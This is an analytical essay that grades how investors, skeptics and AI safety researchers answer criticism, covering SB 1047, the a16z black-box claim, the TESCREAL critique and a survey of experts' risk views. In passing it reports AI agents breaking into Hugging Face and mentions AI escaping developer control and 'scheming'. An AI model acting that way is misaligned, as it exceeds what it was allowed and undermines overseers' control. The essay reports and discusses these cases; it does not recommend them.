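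Much of that is true, but it doesn't hold everywhere. LeCun has a Turing Award, a company and easy access to the press, and the conferences give safety no special prominence. Clark also qualified his remark, writing that without a coordinated global slowdown, the world is left with powerful technology developing at breakneck speed. His own company is one of those developing it, and having a worried founder does not by itself give it the power to slow development down.

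The change takes an argument away from each side. Skeptics can no longer say that serious people aren't worried, and people who warn of catastrophe can no longer blame every rejection on their own lack of status. Clark deserves a hearing on what his company expects to build, because he is in a position to know, but his rank doesn't make his opinion about what would happen next any more credible. Skeptics who are outranked by founders and prizewinners are entitled to ask for their reasoning, just as the people whom the AAAI panel called futurists were in 2009.

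## Whether investors and companies that dismiss the risk are publicly accountable

When a large investment firm writes to the White House about AI, officials pay attention even though the letter hasn't been peer reviewed. Longino's four conditions don't fit such a firm very well, because they describe a community whose members share the aim of finding something out, and an investment firm owes its backers a profit. Its partners have no duty to publish their reasoning, and nobody expects them to give rivals a platform.

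But someone who tells a legislator that AI is safe is asking to be believed, so it is fair to expect some of what researchers owe one another. Four questions keep the parts of Longino's conditions that still make sense:

- Does the speaker disclose any financial interest in the matter?
- Does the speaker give evidence that other people can check?
- Does the speaker correct errors, and tell the people who heard the original claim?
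- Does the speaker answer critics in public?

The question about financial interests is a weak substitute for asking about equality of authority. If money has helped someone get a hearing, the listeners should at least know where it came from. Corrections and answers are forms of uptake, so the earlier grades apply to them too.

### Andreessen's case for going faster

Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), published the nearly 7,000-word essay "Why AI Will Save the World" on 6 June 2023. Guzman (2023) reports in *Marc Andreessen, the VC who famously said software will ‘eat the world,’* that Andreessen wanted people to stop "freaking out" about AI. SiliconANGLE's *Actually, AI will save the world, not destroy it* (2023) describes his vision of the future as almost utopian.

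Andreessen's essay comes close to pure dismissal. The best case one can build from it starts with LeCun and Zador's point that machines have no drives. Andreessen adds that AI is mathematics and code that people build, own and control, so it will no more decide to kill us than a toaster will.

The second is that fear of AI serves established companies. Andreessen compares the debate to Prohibition, when Baptists sincerely wanted to ban alcohol and bootleggers wanted a ban because they would profit from it. In his view, the Baptists are people who sincerely worry about AI, and the bootleggers are executives who want regulation to protect them from startups.

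The third is that delay causes deaths. In the essay, Andreessen expects AI to speed up medicine and science. He made the conclusion explicit that October in his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto", writing that slowing AI down would kill people it could have saved.

Russell had already answered the first part with his coffee robot example. The argument about lives is better, because people who want to slow AI down often say little about the harm a delay would do. Suppose AI would save a million lives a year, and a safety rule delays it by one year. With about eight billion people alive, the rule still saves more lives than are lost to the delay if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than 1 in 8,000. People who dismiss the risk will say that no rule could do that, while those who put the risk at 5% will think it quite possible. The argument therefore can't replace an estimate of the risk, but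 supporters of a rule do have to explain how it would reduce that risk.

Andreessen discussed the essay at length in Stratechery's *An Interview with Marc Andreessen about AI*. The interviewer told readers that he generally agreed with Andreessen about AI but had tried to press him. Andreessen faced more scrutiny there than he would have in a social media post, but he wasn't answering a critic.

### The claim that AI models are no longer opaque

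A developer can print out every number in a neural network and still not know why it gave a particular answer, which is why people call AI models black boxes. This matters for safety because a model may behave well in tests for reasons that will not hold elsewhere, and nobody can yet reliably detect this by looking inside.

In 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz submitted evidence to a House of Lords committee's inquiry into large language models. *Andreesen Horowitz—written evidence on Large Language Models* made some reasonable points, such as that academics could not afford to do much research on these models if companies stopped releasing them openly. But it also said of the black box problem that "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue", and that this ensured the integrity of open-source models. The firm made the same claim in an open letter to President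 Biden that November.

Its co-signers included LeCun, the programmer John Carmack, the economist Tyler Cowen and a dozen others, according to *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, a page on If Anyone Builds It, the companion site to a book that predicts human extinction. The Press Herald also lists the heads of the AI companies Replit and Mistral and of the retail software company Shopify. Someone at the White House might well have assumed that such distinguished people had checked what they signed.

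The claim was false. The researchers best placed to judge it work on mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reconstruct what a neural network is computing. Google DeepMind's lead in that field called the claim "massively against the scientific consensus" (Lovely, *Lies and deception*). In one of the most widely publicised advances of that autumn, Anthropic had picked out recognisable concepts inside a model, but only a small one with a single layer. Fourteen months after the letter to Biden, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) still listed things the field did not know how to do. Its contributors included researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Harvard and MIT, so this was not just one group's opinion.

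Anthropic may share some of the blame. Casper (2024), in *EIS XIII Reflections on Anthropic's SAE Research Circa May*, suspects that the company's publicity helped create the impression that researchers had solved the problem. Commenters replied that Anthropic had said plainly how much remained to be done, and that the error was Andreessen Horowitz's. Casper called their points "basically fair" but still thought that grand claims about interpretability had contributed. Even if Anthropic oversold its work, Andreessen Horowitz has its own technical experts and should have asked one of them before writing to a president.

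Martin Casado, a partner at the firm, later acknowledged under questioning that the statement wasn't true. Carmack said he "hadn't proofread" it. Casado's admission is a stated revision, so he gets a 3. The firm gets a provisional 0, because a correction on social media doesn't reach a House of Lords committee, and neither Lovely nor If Anyone Builds It mentions any correction to the officials who had received the claim. Lovely also found that Casado still had the claim pinned to the top of his Twitter page months after retracting it. The firm did not respond to Lovely's request for comment. A letter of correction to the committee would be enough to change the firm's grade.

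### What California's bill would have done to developers

The dispute over California's Senate Bill 1047 was less one-sided. The bill, which state senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, would have required developers of the largest AI models to test them for catastrophic dangers before release and to be able to shut down any copies they still had. It covered models whose training took at least 10^26 calculations and cost at least $100 million. Andreessen Horowitz set up a website against the bill with a form letter for voters to send, according to Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*.

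The startup incubator Y Combinator organised a letter saying that developers could go to jail "simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". Wiener (2024), in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, called this categorically false. The bill made developers certify facts about their models under penalty of perjury. Perjury means knowingly lying under oath, so a developer who honestly failed to foresee a harm would have committed no crime.

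Andreessen Horowitz had been more careful, saying in *SB 1047 What You Need to Know with Anjney Midha* that a developer who misrepresented a model's capabilities to the new regulator could be jailed for perjury. That is roughly right, but it omits that the misrepresentation must be deliberate. Anyone who accuses "the investors" of lying about jail therefore needs to specify which ones.

The firm's chief legal officer, whom Pirate Wires' *Groundswell of opposition to AI bill 1047* (2024) names as Jaikumar Ramaswamy, answered Wiener in August with a 14-page letter. In Andreessen Horowitz's *Senate Bill 1047* (2024), the firm disclosed that its funds held stakes in nearly 100 AI companies, and then took up his points in turn:

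- **Perjury.** The firm granted that perjury requires purposeful conduct. It argued that executives would still have to swear to vague judgements about risk, and that their lawyers would make them list every conceivable danger until the certificates were useless. This is a sensible objection to the drafting, but it doesn't rescue Y Combinator's claim.
- **Startups.** Wiener said the bill did not apply to them. The firm replied that the number of models above the computing threshold would soon multiply. But a model also had to cost $100 million, so cheaper computing would not by itself have brought small companies under the law. The firm was on firmer ground about fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model. Fine-tuning a covered model with 3 × 10^25 calculations created another covered model, whatever it cost. If 10^26 calculations cost about $100 million, that is some $30 million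 of computing, which a well-funded startup could spend.
- **Civil liability.** Wiener said that people harmed by AI could already sue, and that the bill added only a narrow right for the state's attorney general. The firm answered that existing law often bars negligence claims for purely financial losses when there is a contract. That misses Wiener's point, because the victims of a catastrophe would mostly be strangers with injuries. But the firm was right that fines of up to 30% of a model's computing cost, and court orders to delete it, would be new.
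- **Existing law.** The firm said the bill was unnecessary because making weapons of mass destruction is already a crime. This might deter a terrorist, but it does nothing about an AI system that escapes its developer's control by accident.

The letter deserves a 2, and so does Wiener's. Critics had said that the bill's shutdown rule would end open-source AI, since nobody can switch off a model that other people have downloaded. Wiener said he had never intended that, and amended the bill to exclude models no longer in the developer's possession. Lovely reports that opponents kept making the claim afterward. They included the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who did not mention in her article that Andreessen Horowitz had invested in her company.

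The firm's worst claim was that developers would have to prove their models "can't possibly" be used for hazardous purposes. The bill would have required "reasonable assurance" and stated that this did not mean certainty.

Some opponents of the bill had no money at stake. Wiener's *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024) answers a member of Congress, and Lovely is scathing about the investors but concedes that other critics argued in good faith. The governor vetoed the bill in September 2024.

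### Money in elections

Critics can answer the arguments in a letter, but election spending often doesn't include any. In August 2025, Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed a new super PAC called Leading the Future. Super PACs can raise and spend unlimited sums on American elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future started with more than $100 million in promised funding and later said it had raised $125 million in 2025. Announced totals can include pledges, so the receipts it files with the Federal Election Commission are more reliable.

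Its stated aim is a single national policy on AI in place of differing state laws, and it opposes candidates who it thinks would hold American AI back. It first targeted Alex Bores, a New York assembly member running for Congress, who had sponsored his state's law on the most advanced AI models. People who worry about AI also spend money on politics. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

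Super PACs do fairly well on disclosure, because federal law requires them to report their donors. They offer little to assess on the other three questions. The result of Bores's election wouldn't show whether his law was good or whether AI is dangerous. A donor who wants to persuade outsiders still has to publish an argument elsewhere.

### What the companies behind open models concede

On 24 July 2026, 25 companies and organisations published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter defending models whose weights (the numbers a model learns in training) anyone can download, modify and run. Nvidia hosts the letter, but Willison (2026) says in *Open letters about AI development* that Microsoft shepherded it. Andreessen Horowitz, Meta, Y Combinator and Hugging Face were among the first to sign, and by August it had 235 signatories, including OpenAI.

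The signatories acknowledge that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", that developers can't control weights once released, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They argue that banning open weights would be worse, because defenders against cyberattacks need models as good as the attackers', many outsiders can find flaws that one company would miss, and closed models can fail too. One such failure had just happened, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

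These are respectable arguments, but the concession is a problem for the letter's recommendation to tie protections to "real and demonstrated harms". If a released model turns out to help people make weapons, the evidence will come too late for its developer to recall it. Waiting for evidence of harm works much better for a product that the maker can withdraw. The concession also weakens the argument that humanity will have several chances to stop a dangerous AI, because no single company can switch off a model once thousands of people have copies.

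### Regulatory capture and the companies that warn

Andreessen's point about bootleggers applies to companies that say AI is dangerous and sell it anyway. Regulatory capture happens when companies bend regulation to their own advantage. Ben Horowitz, the firm's other founder, told Axios (*AI startups and academics get louder in DC*, 2024) that parts of Biden's order on AI were "stunningly obviously regulatory capture". This can happen with safety rules. A rule that costs every developer $10 million a year is a minor expense for a company with billions in revenue but could put a startup out of business, so the large company may gain from the rule even though it pays.

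OpenAI's record doesn't fit this story well. It opposed SB 1047, which exempted most startups and would have burdened OpenAI. Its president helped fund the super PAC that opposes state regulation, and the company signed the open-weights letter late, as TechRadar's *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta* reports. Four days after the letter's date, OpenAI's chief scientist signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which asks governments to prepare to slow AI down. People at OpenAI may simply disagree with each other, but a legislator can't easily tell who speaks for the company.

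Anthropic is a better target for the charge. Three days after the open-weights letter, it published its own position, which Willison summarises. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that models could help with cyberattacks and biological attacks, and called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation (training one model on another's output). Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, denied an accusation that it had copied an Anthropic model this way. A crackdown would protect Anthropic's revenue, though it might well make the world safer too. Anthropic also said it had never advocated a ban on open-weight models.

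Anthropic answered its opponents promptly, and anyone can see what it sells. Its evidence is easier to criticize. Casper complains that its interpretability team avoids peer review, shows off selected examples, and does not test whether its methods beat simpler ones at practical tasks. He wonders whether the work is partly "safety washing", meaning research that makes a company look responsible. He says the team knew of this criticism, but he saw no sign in its new paper that the team had acted on it. OpenAI let outsiders investigate the Hugging Face attack, but it set the terms.

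### How much an interest should count

LeCun and Andreessen both treat their opponents' motives as a reason to disbelieve them, and Andreessen's critics do the same to him. This is more justified when the listener has to rely on the speaker's word.

Suppose an expert with no stake in a model would call it safe 90% of the time if it were safe, and 30% of the time if it weren't. Hearing the expert call it safe should triple the odds that it is. Suppose an investor in the model would call it safe 95% of the time if it were, and 80% of the time if it weren't. Hearing the investor call it safe should raise the odds by less than a fifth, even if the investor is sincere, because we would probably have heard the same thing either way.

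If we can check the steps of an argument, we don't have to trust the person making it. Anyone can read the clause on fine-tuning in SB 1047 and see that Andreessen Horowitz had a point, which would be just as valid if the firm owned no AI companies. The firm's claim that the black box problem had been solved looked like part of an argument, but officials could not check it, so for them it was testimony from a firm with a lot to gain.

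Testimony can also be more credible when it goes against the speaker's interests. Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models, so its admission that nobody can recall those models is more credible than the same remark from Anthropic. Amodei also signed *Pacing the Frontier*, even though a slowdown could reduce his company's sales. That counts in his favour, though less than it seems to, because a slowdown that applied to every company might also stop rivals from catching up.

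## Applying the tests evenly to both sides

When Andreessen compares supporters of AI regulation to bootleggers, he attributes their opinion to what they stand to gain. Some academics explain the fear of an AI catastrophe more carefully. They study the people who share it as a community, with its own books, donors and friendships, and describe how the fear spreads within it. Much of what they report is worth knowing. But somebody should look for the same habits among people who aren't afraid before readers use these findings to decide whom to trust.

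### A study of one community

In 2022 Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton began studying what they call the AI safety epistemic community, meaning people who share values and ways of producing knowledge. They published "Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety" in *Ideologies of AI and the consolidation of power*, a 2024 special issue of the journal *First Monday*. To learn how the community grows and sustains itself, they looked at web forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions.

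Ahmed describes the work in *Episode 101* of the philosophy podcast Overthink. Her group started with the FTX Future Fund, a grant-maker that Sam Bankman-Fried financed before his cryptocurrency business collapsed. They found a fairly small network with a lot of money and a shared canon of books, including Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Its members posted research on forums without peer review and quickly built on one another's posts. The network also had its own philanthropies, think tanks and polling organisations. In an interview with Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, Ahmed adds that some computer science professors took FTX money to get out of teaching for a semester, without asking what the donor hoped to promote.

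The paper says that it will not explore parallel communities in depth because its purpose is to describe this one richly. That is a good way to do research. An anthropologist who spends a year in one village doesn't have to study the next one too. The study gives outsiders a reason to count ten forum posts that rely on the same few books as fewer than ten independent opinions.

Testing only safety researchers for insularity gives no reason to think that they are more insular than the people who dismiss them. A doctor can diagnose a fever from one patient's temperature because other doctors have measured thousands of healthy people, but nobody has established how insular a normal research field is.

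In interviews Ahmed makes judgements about the size of the risk that the study can't support. She says on Overthink that institutions "so quickly fell for this hype", and she tells Hendrix that policymakers lose time when they listen to people who talk about speculative risks. She supports one of these judgements by arguing that instructions for making bioweapons have been on the internet for decades and that somebody still has to make the weapon physically. A biologist could assess that argument without knowing who funds whom, and the study of forums doesn't make it stronger or weaker.

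Later work on the subject has kept the same scope. Ahmed's 2025 talk at UC Santa Cruz was announced as a talk about where the idea of AI as an existential risk came from, which leaves open whether the idea is true. *A World in which AI Evaluates AI*, a sociology paper from August 2026, maps who collaborates with whom in a hand-picked set of safety publications. It finds that individual researchers with mixed credentials connect universities to companies, so the network is not entirely closed. A similar map of researchers who dismiss the risk would also be useful.

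### The TESCREAL bundle

Timnit Gebru, who lost her job at Google in the dispute over her paper on language models, wrote a much more sweeping critique with the philosopher Émile Torres for the same special issue. They argue that the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) is driven by a bundle of seven ideologies whose initials spell TESCREAL: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists want to use technology to enhance human bodies and minds, and longtermists give great weight to the distant future.

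Jaiswal (2025) reports that Gebru and Torres based *The TESCREAL Bundle* on writings by the movement's leading figures, investigative journalism about its projects and money, and histories of eugenics and transhumanism. They argue that the seven ideologies descend from twentieth-century eugenics and still have overlapping members. They also find a shared expectation of either utopia or doom, discriminatory attitudes that include a preoccupation with IQ, and very rich supporters.

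Gebru and Torres did look beyond people who worry about AI risk. Their list of supporters includes Bankman-Fried, whose fund paid for work on that risk, and Andreessen, who dismisses it. This is to their credit, but it makes the paper a poor way to explain away the fear of catastrophe. If the same ideologies lie behind both men's views, they can't explain why one worried and the other doesn't.

The paper is mostly a history, which *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page by Gebru's research institute, DAIR, presents as an answer to how AGI became a dominant goal in AI. But one of its arguments doesn't depend on that history. In the abstract, which the Center for Genetics and Society reprints, Gebru and Torres say that engineers can test a system with a specific job, but that nobody can properly test an "undefined" system like AGI for safety. That argument is a problem for skeptics who cite the paper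 against talk of catastrophe, because nobody is in a position to call the risk from a system negligible if it can't be tested for safety.

Brennan, in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, replies that someone can accept the arguments for worrying about advanced AI without accepting transhumanism or the other TESCREAL ideologies. Torres partly agrees, and told Hendrix that many employees of AI companies either reject these visions or don't know how close they are to them. *Against TESCREALISM* objects that a critic can discredit any view by putting it in a set with bad ones. This objection would be decisive if the set were arbitrary, but Gebru and Torres give evidence that the same people and donors appear across it. That evidence helps explain how the ideas became influential, but it doesn't show that an argument about AI is wrong, because having transhumanist supporters doesn't make an argument worse.

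In *Introduction for the special issue*, the editors, Burrell and Metcalf (2024), do turn the criticism on mainstream computer science, arguing that the power, wealth and ideology of a few industrialists limit what people can say in its publications. Part of their evidence is that reviewers elsewhere had found the issue's papers too negative or too general. Those reviewers may have been protecting the industry, or the papers may have overgeneralised. An outsider would have to read the reviews to know. The contributors then reviewed one another's work, in what Metcalf calls a "supportive peer review process". Anyone who distrusts safety researchers for assessing each other's work should have some of the same doubts here.

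### How insular AI safety is compared with other fields

Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* comes closest to a comparison. It was written from within the AI safety community it criticises, and it discloses that Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. That donor has given more than $205 million to groups working on advanced AI since January 2024.

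The essay finds all four of the usual faults. Some safety researchers publish mainly on LessWrong, and one reason they gave for avoiding machine learning conferences was that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to. A small circle of donors pays for much of the training and research. Colleagues live together and date each other, and METR has hired from the AI companies whose models it evaluates. On shared assumptions, the essay quotes researchers who warn that people worried about AI may read too much into signs of "scheming" by AI systems. They compare this to mistakes made 50 years ago in research on whether apes could learn language.

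Unlike Ahmed, Transformer checks for some of these faults outside AI safety. It reports that machine learning researchers of all kinds rely on preprints, that overworked reviewers hand their reviews to ChatGPT, and that academics marry each other so often that universities have a name for the problem. It still calls AI safety "especially walled off", but gives no figures to support the comparison, such as how often safety researchers write papers with outsiders compared with other computer scientists. The claim may well be true. Safety researchers cluster in London and the San Francisco Bay Area, but so do many people who build AI.

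Three of the essay's interviews point to unequal scrutiny in the other direction. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, says that until quite recently most academics dismissed the field as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra of Harvard compares their suspicion to what people feel when someone tries to recruit them to a religion. That reaction is understandable, especially given some of what appears on LessWrong, but it means judging arguments by who makes them. A former OpenAI researcher says the company set a "much, much lower bar" for claims about how good AI would be than for claims about its downsides. This is one anonymous person's account, but if it is accurate, one of the companies that critics accuse of exaggerating the danger was less strict about optimistic claims.

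### When a prize counts as openness

Different readers interpret some of the evidence differently. Ahmed and her colleagues count prize competitions among the practices that hold the safety community together. In 2022 the FTX Future Fund offered prizes of between $15,000 and $1.5 million for work that would inform its assumptions about AI. After FTX went bankrupt, Beckstead updated *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize* to say that the prizes would probably never be paid and to direct entrants to a similar contest at Open Philanthropy.

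A contest like this does attract newcomers and give them a reason to read the canon, but the sponsor is also paying people to find its mistakes. *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft 2023) reports that Open Philanthropy received 135 entries. Open Philanthropy also gave a separate $75,000 prize to the Forecasting Research Institute for its write-up of the 2022 tournament, in which superforecasters put the risk of extinction from AI far lower than AI experts did. A donor who wanted only agreement probably wouldn't have chosen that work. Andreessen Horowitz doesn't appear to have offered a prize for the best case that AI could cause a catastrophe.

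The contest is good evidence of a venue for criticism but weaker evidence of uptake, which would require Open Philanthropy to have answered the entries or changed its views because of them. In the interviews for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), people who work on AI safety list the movement's mistakes, including too little independent thought. The same caution applies here, because admitting a mistake to an interviewer is easier than correcting it.

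### Explaining the skeptics away

People who fear a catastrophe make the same mistake about skeptics. Yampolskiy attributes their doubts to the wrong expertise, and his survey with Ambartsoumean sorts objections by the error supposedly behind them. Newton calls doubt "denialism" and suggests that it spares people from thinking about AI. Other writers point to the money that investors would lose if governments regulated AI.

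Each of these explanations also fits people who worry about the danger, so none of them helps us decide which side is right. A safety researcher may know as little about hospitals or armies as a skeptic. Denial is comfortable, but it is also flattering to believe you are one of the few people who can save the world. Investors profit from dismissing the danger, but a researcher on a safety grant would need a new job if the danger turned out to be imaginary.

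*Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology* treats Gebru and Torres as they treated others, tracing their complaints about utopian thinking to Christian theological disputes of the early and mid-twentieth century. Even if this history is right, it doesn't show that the complaints are unfair.

Criticising everyone doesn't by itself make a critique even-handed, either. Tech Policy Press' *The Myth of AGI* tells readers to ask what social problems anyone who speaks of AGI's promise or threat wants to paper over. The question applies to enthusiasts and pessimists alike, but it presumes that they all have something to hide. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Angela Müller and Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch also fault both camps for neglecting questions of responsibility. That may be good advice about priorities, but it doesn't show how either camp handles objections, and people who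 side with neither camp can ignore their critics too.

### Three defences of unequal scrutiny

**Extraordinary claims.** One defence is that people who predict the end of humanity should expect harder questions. This justifies asking them for strong evidence, but not asking only them who reviewed their papers and who pays their salaries. Those questions are about conduct and apply to anyone who wants to be believed. As the earlier discussion of Bayes' rule showed, someone who puts the risk near zero is also making a claim that needs support.

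**Influence on policy.** Metcalf told Hendrix that organisations linked to effective altruism and longtermism spend $10 million a year on fellowships in Congress. Hendrix also mentions a Senate forum at which Chuck Schumer asked everyone in the room for their probability of doom. Such influence is a good reason to study safety researchers, and it was a good reason for Ahmed to start in 2022, when their ideas were moving into government. But it is equally a reason to study anyone else who tries to influence officials, such as the donors behind the super PAC Leading the Future. According to Tech Policy Press, promises of AGI also helped to motivate a ten-year ban on state AI regulation that the House of Representatives passed as part of a funding bill. So this defence justifies studying whoever has influence at the time, including skeptics.

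**Concentrated philanthropy.** If one donor supports most of a field, its researchers may avoid conclusions the donor would dislike, and the donor may pick people who already agree. This is the best of the defences because it bears on how much weight the researchers' agreement deserves. Suppose ten independent groups each produce evidence that doubles the odds of some claim. Together they multiply the odds by 2^10, or about a thousand. If all ten repeat the same report, the odds only double. Groups with a common donor fall somewhere in between.

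The same discount applies wherever funding is concentrated. If the founders of ten companies in Andreessen Horowitz's portfolio call the danger imaginary, their ten opinions aren't independent. Ahmed complains in Hendrix's interview that forum users have advised each other not to mention their links to effective altruism. If that happens, it deserves criticism, and so does a founder who attacks a safety bill without mentioning that one of their investors opposes it.

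### A procedure that treats both sides alike

A fair comparison requires deciding who belongs to each side, and that decision can determine the result. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue in *What Is AI Safety?* that the field should include all research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, including work on bias and privacy. By that definition Gebru is an AI safety researcher, and the field looks far less like a circle of friends than it does under the narrower definition, which covers only catastrophe. The same problem arises with skeptics, who could be defined as the signatories of one investor's letter or as thousands of computer scientists who have never said anything in public.

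Once the assessor has fixed the membership, the rest of the procedure follows:

1. Match claims by strength. Someone who says the risk is near zero belongs with someone who says catastrophe is near certain. A person who finds the arguments for catastrophe weak belongs with one who finds the arguments for safety weak.
2. Compare the same period. A skeptic writing in 2016 had never seen an AI agent break into a company.
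3. Compare the same kind of speaker in the same kind of place, such as two professors in journals or two executives on podcasts.
4. Spend equal time searching for replies, and use the same scale of uptake for both. An extra afternoon of searching can turn a 0 into a 2.
5. Hide from the graders which side each exchange comes from.

Hiding which side an example comes from is the hardest part, because almost any sentence about AI reveals it. One solution is to retell the exchange in another field. Suppose an engineer publishes a design for a dam whose gates nobody can adjust. A critic objects that the gates will fail in floods unlike any the engineer has measured, and the engineer never replies. This is roughly the exchange between LeCun and Byrnes, and a grader who knows nothing about AI can give it a 0. Or suppose a town planner accuses a rival of wanting to ignore floods, when the rival had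 recommended higher walls. This represents the AI Futures Project's accusation against Narayanan and Kapoor over speculative risk, and it scores a 1.

Whoever writes the disguised version could bias it, so both sides should be able to correct it first, as they did with Carlini's draft. The graders can then guess which side each speaker was on. If they guess right in about ten cases out of twenty, the disguise worked, but eighteen would mean they could still tell the sides apart.

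### The two sides compared

Nobody has carried out this procedure, so the table below uses existing evidence, without matched claims or blind grading. Machine learning conferences have their own column because, based on survey evidence, the researchers who attend them do not dismiss the risk as a group. A cell marked "No evidence" is unresolved and does not count as a fail.

| Test | Machine learning conferences | Academic skeptics | Investors and companies that dismiss the risk | Safety researchers |
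|---|---|---|---|---|
| Venue | Strong before publication and weak afterwards; few papers about catastrophe | A few refereed papers; mostly essays, interviews and social media | No shared venue; critics answer in letters and articles | Fast, open forums and paid contests; much of the work is unrefereed |
| Uptake | Authors answer reviewers but can ignore later refutations. No evidence for claims about catastrophe | Narayanan and Kapoor 2 and 3; LeCun and Mitchell 2 on one objection each and a provisional 0 on another | Andreessen Horowitz 2 on California's bill and a provisional 0 on the black box claim; Casado 3 | AI Futures Project mostly 2, with a 1 and a 3. No evidence for the field as a whole |
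| Public standards | Good for performance; none for catastrophe | Arvind Narayanan has named conditions that would change his mind. No evidence for most others | No evidence of any stated in advance | Some dated forecasts that critics can check; no agreed test for catastrophe |
| Equality of authority | Reviewers don't see authors' names, but companies control the best models; academics long treated alignment as fringe | No evidence on how they treat critics without rank | Money helps them get a hearing. No evidence on how they treat unknown critics | Entry to the Alignment Forum depends on existing members. No evidence on how often good outside arguments get through |

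The row on equality of authority has the least in it. For safety researchers, *From Paperclips to Bombs* adds that LessWrong's moderators check every newcomer's first contribution and that some users' votes count for more than others'. Conferences also have gatekeepers, and an area chair's opinion counts for more than a reviewer's. To compare the two, someone would have to submit the same criticism to LessWrong and a conference under an unknown name, much as Peters and Ceci did with psychology journals.

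The closest comparison on uptake is between Narayanan and Kapoor on one side and the AI Futures Project on the other. They wrote long essays for the public in the same year and answered each other. Both sides did well, but neither dismisses catastrophic risk.

The table has a similar gap at the other extreme. Andreessen, who comes close to pure dismissal, should be compared with somebody who considers catastrophe almost certain, but none of the safety researchers graded holds that view. An obvious candidate is Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whom Torres calls one of the world's leading doomers. *Big Picture AI Safety* has the same gap, because its interviewer approached several people at MIRI and none was available. Yudkowsky has been publishing for more than twenty years, so an assessor would have plenty of objections and replies to grade.

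## Telling confidence that survived criticism from confidence that rests on standing

Two researchers can both put the risk of an AI catastrophe near zero for different reasons. One has read the arguments for worrying and thinks she knows what is wrong with them, so her confidence has survived some criticism. The other has never read them. His confidence rests on standing, because he and his colleagues build AI systems for a living and none of them is worried.

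A survey that asks only for a number can't show why skeptics are confident, but the two explanations predict different patterns across a group. If skeptics are confident because their view survived criticism, the confidence should hold up among those who know the opposing arguments best, and they should be able to state those arguments in a form their opponents would accept. If the confidence rests on standing, it should be highest among those who have encountered the arguments least, and new evidence should change it little. The same test applies to people who are sure that a catastrophe is coming, since some of them may know the skeptics' arguments only from hearing friends mock them.

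### How well AI experts know the arguments

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) examined exposure directly. Field emailed a survey to 1,090 people, mostly people who had published at NeurIPS, and 111 took part. About two-thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers, most of them from the Cambridge fellowship that also funded the study.

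Respondents rated how well they knew four ideas from machine learning and four from AI safety. The safety ideas were the alignment problem, scalable oversight (keeping control of AI that is more capable than its supervisors), instrumental convergence, and coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal to aim AI at what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed. A third of respondents had at most heard of the alignment problem. For instrumental convergence, the idea behind Russell's coffee robot, the figure was 63%. (The abstract says that only 21% had heard of it, but in the results 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well.)

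The respondents least familiar with AI safety concepts were also the least worried. Of those who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15% agreed that we can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated negatively (−0.23) with the belief that people overstate catastrophic risks. Field suggests that some skepticism comes more from not knowing the research than from disagreeing with it.

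The standing explanation predicts this pattern, but the evidence for it is thin. A correlation of −0.23 accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the answers (0.23 squared). The figures on turning AI off are also shaky. If everyone answered, about 26 respondents knew scalable oversight, and 15% of them is four people. Safety researchers' responses to the statement averaged 1.3, on a scale where 1 means strong disagreement. If ten of the 26 were safety researchers and none of those ten agreed, then four of the other 16 did, or 25%, and the gap shrinks from 26 points to 16. In AI Impacts' much larger 2023 survey, the median estimate was the same regardless of how much thought respondents had given the subject.

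The most concerned respondents knew slightly less about machine learning, so skeptics could reverse Field's explanation and argue that people may worry because they don't know how AI works.

### Whether reading causes worry or worry causes reading

People who already worry about AI are more likely to read about AI safety. Field's pattern could therefore appear even if the reading changed nobody's mind.

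In a small experiment within the survey, respondents rated their agreement with nine statements, read one of four randomly assigned passages, and then rated the statements again. Three passages were warnings about technology, including one by Russell on alignment, and the fourth was a WIRED article that didn't mention extinction. Opinions hardly changed after any of the passages. If the skeptics were calm because they didn't know the arguments, reading one should have had some effect. This evidence is weak, though, because a five-minute extract is unlikely to change a settled opinion, and only 87 people were left by the last part of the survey, or about 22 per passage.

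A better design would randomly assign several hundred machine learning PhD students who don't know the safety literature to a ten-week course on the best arguments for expecting a catastrophe, the best arguments against (including Thorstad's paper), or an unrelated subject. They would all estimate the risk before the course, after it and a year later, and write out the case against their own view for opponents to mark. The first group should end up clearly more worried than the third if ignorance keeps people calm, but no more worried if worry leads to reading and not the other way round. The second course is included because ten weeks of one-sided reading might persuade people whichever side it took.

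Field's respondents found Russell's passage the most convincing of the four. Russell is famous and also argues well, so we can't tell whether they were responding to his standing or his argument. Separating the two would take an experiment like the one Peters and Ceci ran on psychology journals. Everyone would read the same passage, but half would be told that a Turing Award winner wrote it and half that an unknown blogger did.

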